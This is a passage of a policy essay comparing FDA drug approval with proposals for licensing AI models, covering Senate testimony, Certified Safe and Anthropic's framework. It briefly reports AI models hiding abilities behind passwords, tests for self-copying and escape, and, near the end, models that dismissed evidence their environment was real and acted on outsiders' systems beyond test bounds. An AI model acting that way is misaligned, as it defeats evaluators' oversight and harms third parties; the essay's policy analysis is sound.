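Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, suspected that the deadlines attached to the fees also caused harm. In 2008 he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. The agency found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published revised figures, which appear in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline, 15 percent later left the market or received a boxed warning, the FDA's most severe, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. Those percentages represent only about a dozen drugs in each group.

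Janet Woodcock, who was in charge of drug evaluation, denied that staff approved drugs before they were ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Drugs approved near the deadline might instead have more problems because reviewers take longer over worrying drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to account for this by comparing similar drugs over a longer period, and still found more problems among the last-minute approvals. They suspect that reviewers run out of time to work on warnings and plans for managing risks. They accept that the deadlines may do more good than harm overall, since patients get drugs sooner.

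Downing and another group of colleagues found the same pattern in 222 newer drugs, approved by the FDA between 2001 and 2010 and followed for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32 percent had at least one new safety problem. There were 123 problems in all: 61 boxed warnings, 59 public safety notices and 3 withdrawals. According to Healio (2017), the rate of problems was 1.9 times as high for drugs approved close to a deadline as for other drugs, and 2.2 times as high for drugs that received accelerated approval.

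The drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest. That makes it hard to argue that speed itself is dangerous, but it doesn't prove that quick reviews are safer, because reviewers may move fastest when the evidence is clearest.

Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. A new warning often means the FDA's monitoring has worked and doctors can keep using the drug, but more carefully. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the FDA later took safety action on 36 of the 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, but only 2 left the market for safety reasons.

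### How much proof should a drug need?

All these studies look back at what the FDA did. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, instead work out how strict it ought to be. They weigh wrongful approval against wrongful delay and look for the standard of proof that does the least harm on average:

expected harm = P(bad drug) × P(approve it) × harm + P(good drug) × P(reject it) × benefit lost

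By convention, a trial's designers allow a 2.5 percent chance that a bad drug, meaning one that does nothing for the disease and has side effects, will pass by luck. If they allow a higher chance, more bad drugs get through, but fewer good ones fail.

The inputs come from an earlier version of the work, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015). They measure harm on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. The side effects of a bad drug score 0.07. Untreated or poorly treated pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it, scores 0.71. Prostate cancer scores 0.05, because most men with it live for years and good treatments already exist. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all new drugs work.

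A trial of a pancreatic cancer drug with 1,027 patients in each group would reject a good drug about 19.1 percent of the time under the usual 2.5 percent standard. The expected harm per patient is 0.5 × 0.025 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.191 × 0.71, or about 0.069. Nearly all of this harm comes from rejecting good drugs. The table gives the same calculation for both diseases, with 2,414 patients per group for prostate cancer. The calculation leaves out harm to patients during the trial, which the full model includes.

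| | Bad drugs that pass | Good drugs that fail | Expected harm per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, usual standard | 2.5% | 19.1% | 69 |
| Pancreatic cancer, best standard | 27.9% | 1.2% | 14 |
| Prostate cancer, usual standard | 2.5% | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| Prostate cancer, best standard | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.9 |

For someone dying of pancreatic cancer, taking a useless drug does a little harm, but missing a cure means losing almost everything, so it makes sense to accept a more than one-in-four chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For prostate cancer, the side effects are worse than the loss of a new treatment, and the usual standard is slightly too lax. Applying the pancreatic cancer standard to prostate cancer would raise the expected harm to nearly 10 per 1,000. On this analysis, the FDA is too strict about some diseases and not strict enough about others, including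 diabetes.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of new drugs work. If only one in ten did, the best standard for the same pancreatic cancer trial would let through about 8.5 percent of ineffective drugs instead of 27.9 percent, which is still looser than 2.5 percent, but by much less. An easier standard would also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs, so the share that work would probably fall. The model also leaves out how hard it is to test a drug once it is on sale.

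### What doctors do without the FDA's approval

The freedom that Klein and Tabarrok pointed to is known as off-label prescribing. In a 2006 study, David Radley and colleagues found that 21 percent of prescriptions for common drugs in the United States were off-label, and that 73 percent of those off-label prescriptions had little or no scientific support.

Tewodros Eguale and colleagues examined the effects of off-label prescribing in a 2016 study of 46,000 patients in Quebec. Patients had harmful side effects about 44 percent more often when they took a drug off-label. Almost all of the difference came from uses without strong evidence behind them, while off-label uses with good evidence were about as safe as approved ones. This supports Klein and Tabarrok's view that doctors can use a drug well without FDA approval. It also suggests that when strong evidence isn't required, doctors often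 prescribe without it.

Within a few months, Covid produced both a good and a bad example of doctors prescribing approved drugs for a new use. Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that the FDA approved in the 1950s for other conditions. In June 2020 the British RECOVERY trial reported that the drug cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41 percent to 29 percent. American doctors could start using it for Covid that day, without any company applying for FDA approval. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, was just as easy to prescribe, and doctors gave it to many Covid patients that spring, but the same trial found that it didn't help.

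Doctors had no reliable way to tell these two drugs apart until RECOVERY tested them. Many experts had advised against steroids for Covid, and the trial found no benefit from dexamethasone in patients who didn't need oxygen, and possibly some harm. So the case for skipping the FDA's permission is much stronger here than the case for skipping the trial. The dexamethasone result came less than 100 days after the trial began, partly because British hospitals enrolled thousands of patients with very little paperwork.

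### Review time, trial time and the FDA's current standards

According to Gieringer, the FDA often took two years or more to review an application in the 1970s, and companies spent most of a decade developing a drug. The agency now aims to decide within six months on drugs that offer a major advance and within ten months on most others, after an initial check of the application. Human trials commonly take six years or more. Even if the FDA approved every application on the day it arrived, patients would usually get a drug less than a year sooner.

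Some review delays produce almost no new information. Generics copy drugs that doctors have used for years, yet Mulligan reports that the FDA's median time to approve one in 2015 was 42 months. The law calls for 180 days. When only one company made a generic, it sold for just 6 percent less than the original brand, but when three did, the discount was 56 percent. Hiring more reviewers to clear such backlogs is easier to defend than shortening trials, which leaves regulators and doctors knowing less about the drug.

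The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two good trials before approving a drug, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains. If each trial has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a useless drug, such a drug will pass both about once in 1,600 times. Since 1997 the law has let the agency accept one trial with supporting evidence, and it has often done so, particularly for cancer and rare diseases. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that this would become the default.

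In June 2025 the FDA also announced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision within one or two months. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with what researchers already know and so can need fewer patients. Companies using these trials must do more work beforehand to show that the design is reliable, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026). But the agency has not loosened every requirement. In May 2025 it said it would want new placebo-controlled trials before approving Covid boosters for healthy people under 65.

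It is too early to know whether the one-trial default will save lives. Among cancer drugs with accelerated approval that later prompted a safety action, the median time to the first action was 2.2 years, so useful evidence about drugs approved under the new policy is unlikely before 2028.

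## Who proposed approving AI models like drugs, and what did they ask for?

Most people who have proposed drug-style approval for AI were not rationalists and had never attacked the FDA. Several admired it. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, dates the current run of proposals to 2017. Proposals have since come from people including a government lawyer, the head of OpenAI and a Nobel prize winner. Rationalists, including a writer who suggested the idea on LessWrong in 2022, make up a small part of the group. The charge of inconsistency applies only to people who want both a weaker regulator for drugs and a stronger one for AI.

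### An agency for algorithms

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) made an early and detailed case for approving algorithms like drugs. Andrew Tutt was then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, writing in a personal capacity. He was concerned about machine learning, in which programmers train software on examples instead of writing out every rule. The people who build such a program may not be able to predict its failures or explain them afterwards. When IBM's Watson played *Jeopardy!*, it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, and its engineers could only guess why. The mistake was harmless on a quiz show, but Tutt expected similar software to drive cars, assist surgeons and run the power grid.

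Tutt proposed that nobody should be able to sell or distribute certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a federal agency had approved them. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and adequately safeguarded against misuse. For example, the agency might require self-driving software to match the safety record, mile for mile, of a typical car driven in 2012. It could also approve the software for highways only. He suggested legal penalties for using an algorithm outside its approved purpose, which would be stricter than the rules on off-label prescribing. Most algorithms would need no approval, and for some the agency could require only disclosure or an outside check.

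Tutt chose the FDA as his model partly because some drugs, like some algorithms, are used without anyone fully understanding how they work. He was also impressed by how Congress had repeatedly given the agency more power after people died, and he wanted an algorithm agency to exist before a comparable disaster. He called the FDA perhaps the world's most popular and effective regulator. He took some of its history from a paper published by the Independent Institute, the think tank behind Klein and Tabarrok's website, but drew the opposite lesson. He credits the FDA with delaying thalidomide and does not try to count the patients who died waiting for other drugs. He quotes Yudkowsky in a footnote on how different AI minds could be from one another, but the dangers he describes are crashes and blackouts, and he does not discuss extinction.

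Two years later, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell asked for something similar in *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*. They complained that developers usually test only whether new code runs as expected, which they compared to checking a drug for contaminants without testing its active ingredient. They wanted an oversight body to examine how algorithms affect people and to scrutinize riskier ones more closely, as the FDA is stricter about drugs than about nutritional supplements. They were concerned about harm to people's independence of thought and to political life.

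Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also had a larger worry, that humans could lose control of AI. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, told senators that his research over the previous decade had been about how humans can keep control of machines more powerful than themselves. But he had first argued for drug-style trials on the grounds of manipulation and politics.

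### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Congress began to take an interest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and well-known critic of current AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record, shows that the senators had varied fears. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it with a fake recording of his own voice. He listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and fraud, and said his biggest nightmare might be the loss of millions of jobs. Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

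The best-known answers were replies to Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. According to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, he asked the witnesses to assume, among other things, that some people in AI might use it, deliberately or not, to kill everyone. He then asked what two or three reforms they would make if they were in charge. Marcus first asked for a safety review like the FDA's before a company deployed a system widely. He also wanted an agency to monitor systems in use, and Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* reports that the agency would have had the power to recall them.

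Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. The agency would write safety standards, with specific tests that a model had to pass before release. One test would check whether the model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts, not just the company or the agency, would audit the results. Because Altman said "effort", his license might cover building a model as well as releasing it, while Marcus's review would apply only once a company wanted to reach a large number of people.

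Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared AI to nuclear power, pointing out that nobody can build a reactor without a license. Altman and Marcus agreed that AI needed an agency. IBM's Montgomery disagreed because she wanted to build on existing regulators, though she conceded that some AI tools might need a license. Graham was baffled by IBM's position, and he asked Altman why he was so willing to be regulated. Altman replied that OpenAI had been open about the technology's dangers as well as its benefits.

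Altman's support for licensing may have been self-interested, since a license is easier for a rich company to get than for a small competitor. But in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he had called on his blog for governments to regulate superhuman AI. By May 2025 he had changed his position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

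Marcus worried more about unreliable systems than unstoppable ones. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) told senators that chatbots could influence what teenagers believe and that he saw no immediate way to guarantee their safety. He thought satellite navigation and ordinary search engines posed no particular threat. He also wanted AI companies to pay for their own inspections, which might include random audits.

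At least four senators at the hearing supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Two days later, one of them, Peter Welch of Vermont, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act with Michael Bennet of Colorado. The bill would have created a five-member commission to write rules for large online platforms. Welch and Bennet had expanded an earlier version to include companies whose software generates content, but most of the harms they described came from social media. The commission could have demanded audits and fined companies, but the bill did not require anyone to get a model approved before releasing it. People often list the bill among the proposals for an "FDA for AI", though it was closer to the laws that govern broadcasting.

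Blumenthal and Hawley came closer to licensing in September 2023, when they published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep its license, a company would have to test its models before deployment and report incidents afterward. The outline covered both threats to national security and the sort of harm that Marcus described.

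### Licensing to prevent a catastrophe

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, published *Frontier AI Regulation* with more than 20 co-authors, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were concerned about public safety, especially about models that might escape human control or help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A company might not discover such an ability until after it had released the model, and once others had copied the model, nobody could take it back.

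Anderljung and his colleagues recommended that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report on their work, and find a way to enforce the standards. One option was to require a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, "and potentially to develop it as well". Another was to let a supervisory agency punish companies that broke the rules, without approving each model first. They presented licensing as normal in dangerous industries, including aviation, power generation, banking and drug manufacturing. The FDA was therefore one example among several, and their argument did not depend on it being an especially good regulator.

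They also cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs. The poll is weak evidence of public demand, because few people had used a system like ChatGPT then, and a question that mentions a familiar agency probably measures trust in that agency as much as views on AI. It does suggest that the comparison with drugs helped supporters of licensing, since most of the public does not share the rationalists' opinion of the FDA.

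The Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, went further in April 2024, when it published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The group's founders were close to the rationalist community and thought that advanced AI might cause human extinction, perhaps soon. The bill would have created a federal agency and required permits for the most worrying models, starting before training. The agency would also have tracked the specialized chips used to train them, and it could have ordered a company to stop in an emergency. Developers of narrower tools, such as fraud detectors and self-driving cars, could have filled in a short form to be exempted from most of these rules.

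The Center had announced its plans on LessWrong in August 2023, and many of the replies resembled the community's complaints about the FDA. Skeptics predicted a powerful, opaque bureaucracy that did not understand AI and would end up serving the companies it was supposed to control. They also doubted the Center's assurance that its plans would affect few companies. One reader who was sympathetic to strict rules agreed that any agency strong enough to stop a runaway AI would be oppressive if it governed ordinary technology, but thought such powers acceptable for AI because it belonged with nuclear and biological weapons. This reader mainly doubted that the agency could find staff, since the people who understood AI well enough to run it would probably hate the job.

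Another reader complained that the LessWrong members most frightened of AI were now using the site to promote policies, and that they mentioned the costs only to play them down. The site had always included people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at around one in a thousand, and others who were just interested in intelligence as a subject. The complaint is hard to assess because it gave few examples. But it shows that rationalists had noticed the tension in their own community well before outsiders made much of it, and that some of them rejected AI licensing for the same reasons they disliked drug regulation. Several participants thought the real disagreement was about the size of the danger. Someone who thinks AI has a one in three chance of killing everybody will put up with many more faults in a regulator than someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand.

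Among the early licensing proposals, the charge of inconsistency comes closest to fitting the Center's, but even there it depends on the individual, since people could support the bill without sharing Alexander's views on the FDA. The people who have written at length on both subjects are mostly essayists, not drafters of legislation. They include Alexander, Mowshowitz, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who takes up the question in an essay.

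### Making companies prove their claims

Some other supporters of approval distrusted talk about extinction, or at least did not rely on it. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote *Safe before sale* (2023) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies the effects of data and AI on society. They proposed a licensing regime for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Because a fault in one of these models can turn up in all the products that depend on it, they thought a regulator should follow a model from its early design until well after release, and that the developer should have to prove it safe before selling it. They compared foundation models to the riskiest class of medical devices, which the FDA also approves. They praised the agency's culture as well as its legal powers.

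In late 2023, the AI Now Institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists, including several FDA specialists, to work out which of the agency's powers would be useful for AI, since people kept invoking an "FDA for AI" without saying what they meant. In a memo on the discussion, the institute called the phrase a blunt metaphor and did not endorse copying the agency. The participants did not agree on everything, but the memo describes approval before release as potentially the strongest point at which to intervene, because that is when a company has the most reason to cooperate.

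The memo focuses on accountability. A company that buys an AI system is often more powerful than the people it uses the system on. For instance, an employer might use software to reject job applicants, who would have no say in which software it chose and no way to check whether it worked. For this reason, the institute thought approval suited particular applications better than the general models underneath them. It also thought developers should have to keep proper records, and that fines should be large enough to matter to the world's biggest companies.

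AI Now also wanted companies to show that their products bring benefits, much like the effectiveness requirement for drugs that Friedman wanted Congress to repeal. The institute found this one of the most attractive parts of the drug model, because companies make large claims for AI and independent researchers often cannot reproduce published results. People who mainly fear extinction have less use for such a rule, because a model that works extremely well may worry them more than one that doesn't.

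Some of those involved had also criticized the FDA, but for being too lenient rather than too strict. Reshma Ramachandran, a doctor who took part in the discussion, has objected to the agency approving drugs on weak evidence. So has Joseph Ross, another participant, who worked with Downing on both studies of FDA approvals discussed earlier. The memo warns that the FDA may become too responsive to drug companies because they pay for its reviews. These critics' support for strict AI rules is consistent with their wanting a stricter FDA.

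Like Tutt, Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* draws on past drug disasters and treats the FDA's history as a success story. It begins with the poisonings of 1937 and presents the law that followed as a way of building public trust.

### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton brought new attention to the idea in October 2026. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On October 6, on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, he said that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that their products are safe before releasing them. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, he said that satisfying the FDA takes a drug company a great deal of work and about a billion dollars, and he thought AI should face at least that much.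 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had also compared AI approval to drug approval in 2026.

The FDA's critics see the billion dollars as the system's main flaw. Hinton cited the same figure as evidence of how seriously society takes the safety of medicines. He did not discuss what patients lose, and nothing in his remarks suggests that he thinks the FDA is too strict.

Hinton had come across the idea at a closed briefing for US senators, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese account. KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) notes that he spoke at a briefing Bernie Sanders led on September 16, which was probably the same one. Hinton does not believe anybody can stop AI, and he values what it can do for science and medicine. But he fears that companies are already using AI to improve AI, which could quickly make it much more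 capable. OpenAI had also recently held back its newest model because of doubts about whether it would obey instructions and stay within its permissions.

Under his proposal, a government regulator would decide whether a model could be released. He left most of the details open, including which models would need approval and what evidence would be enough. A rule that applied only at release would miss some of what he fears, because a company could use an unapproved model internally to build a better one. The Center for AI Policy's permit requirements would have covered that case because they began before training.

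A week after the interview, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international AI regulator. The letter also asked that companies' security breaches be made public, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. A reporting rule like this needs much less staff and preparation than an approval agency, which would have to hire expert reviewers and agree on tests before it could judge its first model. Hinton guessed that there might be only a year or two left before things became much worse.

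## How would approval of a frontier model work, and where does the drug model not fit?

Few of the people who called for drug-style approval of AI explained how an agency would carry it out. *Certified Safe* (2024), one of the most detailed attempts, describes a procedure for an imaginary Federal AI Administration. It borrows more from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft than from the FDA. Anthropic (2026) proposed a lighter system in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June alongside an essay by Dario Amodei. Under that plan, the government could block a dangerous model, but companies would not need approval for every model.

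To see how the full procedure would work, suppose that a company called Larkfield wants to build a general-purpose model called Heron.

### Permission to train

Larkfield first tells the agency how much computation it plans to use. *Certified Safe* sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, though the agency could also regulate a slightly smaller model with an unusual design. Heron will need 3 × 10^26, so the rules apply to it. The FDA has no such cutoff, and a new drug needs approval however little it cost to develop. An AI agency would need one because people train enormous numbers of models, and hardly any of them could cause a catastrophe. But developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model today may miss some in a few years. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers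 that training adjusts, outscored the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

Larkfield must then get permission to train Heron. In its application, Larkfield describes the design, training data, schedule and intended users, and forecasts how well Heron will perform at several points during training. The agency uses these forecasts to decide what precautions Larkfield needs, since a more capable model is a more attractive target for thieves and belongs in a better-defended data center. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks the application before training starts.

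The nearest equivalent for drugs is the Investigational New Drug application, but a drug company can usually make the compound and test it on animals before filing one. Carpenter and Ezell explain why AI might need an earlier check. A drug that fails its trials stays on the shelf and is unlikely to hurt anyone. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief who copies it gets the whole product without paying the $100 million or more it cost to train.

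### Testing the model

Suppose Larkfield predicts that a third of the way through training, Heron will solve 40 percent of a set of hard programming problems, give or take 5 points, but Heron solves 60 percent. Larkfield then has to revise its later forecasts, and the agency can demand tighter security or halt the training, much as the FDA can halt a trial that looks dangerous. This gives Larkfield a reason to forecast honestly, since guessing too low risks a halt and guessing too high means paying for security it doesn't need.

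During the several months Heron takes to train, Larkfield and the agency agree on requirements for its release and on a test for each one, much as a drug company and the FDA do before Phase 3. The FAA's requirements for aircraft are specific. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had to meet 32 extra conditions because of its unusual features, including stairs between its decks.

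Nobody has written such a list for AI. *Certified Safe* advises that the requirements should each be specific and testable and should together cover everything important, but it doesn't supply them. It counts writing them, and finding tests that prove a model meets them, among the hardest unsolved problems. So the procedure sets out in detail who gives which document to whom, but is much vaguer about what would make Heron safe enough to release.

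Once training ends, Larkfield runs the agreed tests, and its testers try to provoke the worst behavior they can. Larkfield then submits the results with an argument that Heron meets each requirement. The agency's staff get full access to the model. They repeat some of the tests, without telling Larkfield in advance which ones, and run private tests of their own. The FDA could hardly repeat a Phase 3 trial, which would take years and thousands more patients. Rerunning a software test is often cheap, so in this respect approval should be easier for AI than for drugs.

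Cheating may also be easier. Volkswagen put software in 11 million cars that lowered their emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have shown that a model's abilities can stay hidden until someone enters a password. The agency would therefore have to make sure that Larkfield released the same Heron that the agency had tested. Larkfield might also secretly use an unapproved copy internally, and *Certified Safe* relies heavily on whistleblowers to expose that.

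The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX shows how approval can fail. During the process, Boeing obtained an exemption from one requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems on the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

### Approval, conditions and recall

If Heron fails a requirement, Larkfield can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a more limited release. For example, suppose Heron refuses to help with biological weapons, but anyone who can alter the model can remove the refusals. The agency might let Larkfield offer Heron through its own website but forbid it to publish the model file for download.

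The approval comes with a document that sets out the permitted uses and the safeguards Larkfield must keep in place. The document resembles a drug label, but there is no equivalent of off-label prescribing. Larkfield would break the law if it deployed Heron in any way the document didn't allow.

After release, Larkfield reports incidents, as drug companies do, and the agency inspects the company's offices and data centers. The two also retest Heron from time to time with the latest methods, because a model, unlike a pill, can become more capable after approval when somebody writes better software around it.

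If something goes wrong, the agency can suspend the approval, as the FAA grounded one version of the 737 MAX in 2024. This could work faster than a drug recall, since Larkfield can switch off Heron for all its customers at once. A recall would achieve very little, though, if Larkfield had let people download Heron.

### Anthropic's lighter version

Under Anthropic's framework, Larkfield could train Heron without asking anybody's permission and release it on the day the company published its test results. Larkfield would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to hire an independent evaluator to read the unredacted safety reports, examine Larkfield's most capable models and publish an opinion on how dangerous they are.

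| | New drug | *Certified Safe* | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Every new drug | Models trained with over 10^26 operations | Models over 10^25, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| Permission to make it | Usually not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Who tests it | The company | The company, and the agency repeats a sample | The company, with an outside evaluator |
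| Release | Only after approval | Only after approval | Allowed unless the government intervenes |
| After release | Injury reports, new warnings, withdrawal | Incident reports, retesting, inspections, recall | Incident reports within 15 days, risk reports every six months, restrictions in extreme cases |

The agency could intervene if Larkfield skipped the required tests or reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also intervene if Larkfield's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine Larkfield, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

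Anthropic offers legislators several ways to limit these powers, including making the agency go to court and stopping it from acting on its own view of how dangerous a model is. Under the second limit, if Larkfield and a properly qualified evaluator both concluded that Heron was safe, officials who disagreed could do nothing. The decision would in effect belong to the evaluator, whom Larkfield had chosen. Anthropic recognizes that companies would look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. This partly resembles regulatory markets, in which the government sets the required outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to check them.

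By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, the framework is a borderline case of approval regulation. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug, whereas Larkfield could release its model unless the agency objected. The framework is still stricter than what OpenAI proposed eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that most of what the plan depends on does not yet exist.

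Anthropic's position may also have shifted since June. The framework opposed overriding state AI laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong. A draft bill of Anthropic's leaked in October, and Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### What counts as the product?

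Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works partly because everyone knows what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule. Thousands of patients take the same one, so researchers can pool their results, and a side effect seen in Ohio is relevant to patients in Texas.

Heron would not stay the same in this way. Larkfield might adjust it every few weeks. A hospital might train it further on medical records, and a software company might connect it to tools that let it run programs and send emails. Any of these changes could make Heron more or less dangerous. Requiring a new approval for every change would bring the agency more applications than it could handle, but if no change needed approval, the version people used could be very different from the one the agency tested.

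It is also unclear who should apply. The hospital controls how its staff use Heron, but it probably lacks the expertise and access to test the model properly. Larkfield has both but may not know what the hospital is doing. With drugs, licensed doctors and pharmacists stand between the manufacturer and the patient, and nobody plays that role for AI. *Certified Safe* deals with the problem by regulating the model but not the products that other companies build on it. That keeps the agency's job manageable but ignores some of the places where harm is most likely.

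### Harms that nobody can count

Drug regulators have a good idea of what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have spent decades learning how to detect liver damage, how often it happens and what it leads to. They can't foresee every side effect, but they can estimate the risk of many of the likely ones.

No such record exists for the worst dangers of AI. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be harder still, because nobody can be sure the list is complete. They compare AI safety tests to the stress tests regulators apply to banks. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not consider a large enough fall in house prices.

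Running more tests on a model only partly helps. If testers try 10,000 requests and see no dangerous answers, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But at that rate, a model handling 100 million requests a day could still give up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of real ones, but someone planning an attack will search for requests the testers didn't think of.

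Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule. They say regulators should also consider how people would respond to a danger as it developed. That is sensible, but an agency would still need to decide what number to put into its calculation.

### Risks to people who never used it

A drug's side effects usually fall on the person who takes it, so medicine relies heavily on informed consent and warning labels. A patient with cancer, for example, can decide that a treatment is worth a one in fifty chance of heart damage.

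If Heron helped somebody start an epidemic, most of the victims would be people who had never used it and had no chance to read a warning or weigh the benefits. Vaccines made from live viruses pose a small risk to people who don't take them, but most medicines pose almost none.

Kelsey could protect most Americans from thalidomide by keeping it off the American market. An American agency that rejected Heron would protect them much less if a similar model were released abroad, since a cyberattack or an epidemic can start anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that AI approval would need far more international agreement than drug approval does. They also worry that companies might move to countries with looser rules.

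### Why approval might still work

Carpenter and Ezell still don't reject approval for AI. They think the conditions for it may not exist yet, and they give several reasons why that could change.

The most practical advantage for a regulator is that frontier models are expensive to train. Training one takes huge data centers and a lot of electricity, so few companies can do it, and the firms that rent out computing power can see it happening. An agency can monitor five or ten large companies much more easily than thousands of small ones. This advantage would shrink if cheaper training methods let smaller companies catch up.

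These companies would also soon need approval for another model. A drug company tries to keep a good reputation with the FDA because its future profits depend on drugs the agency has not yet approved. This incentive seems much weaker once a drug is on sale. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. An AI agency would probably do better to ask for the most important tests before release than to accept promises of tests afterwards.

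Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug regulation began without most of what it now relies on. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove bad ones from sale, but most drugs needed no approval. Modern clinical trials and the FDA's powers developed over the following decades, each influencing the other. AI regulation could grow the same way, starting with registration and incident reports and adding approval when the tests are good enough. Other countries would not necessarily compete to have the weakest rules. Europe once had easier standards for drugs than the United States, but it tightened them.

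Carpenter and Ezell themselves raise the objection that the FDA learned much of this from disasters. The country was able to recover from the poisonings of 1937 and write a better law. If the first serious AI disaster is much larger, there may be no chance to do the same. The strength of this objection depends on how likely such a disaster is, and nobody knows how to measure that.

### Harm during the tests

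Requiring approval before release doesn't protect anyone from harm a model causes before then, and in 2026 several models caused trouble while companies and governments were testing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into outsiders' real computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their environment was real.

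A government can make such mistakes too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an Anthropic model called Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, which was the institute's normal practice then but no longer is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in 9 of the 43 runs. In all these cases the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Testers remove these safeguards to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous. An approval regime would require more tests of this kind.

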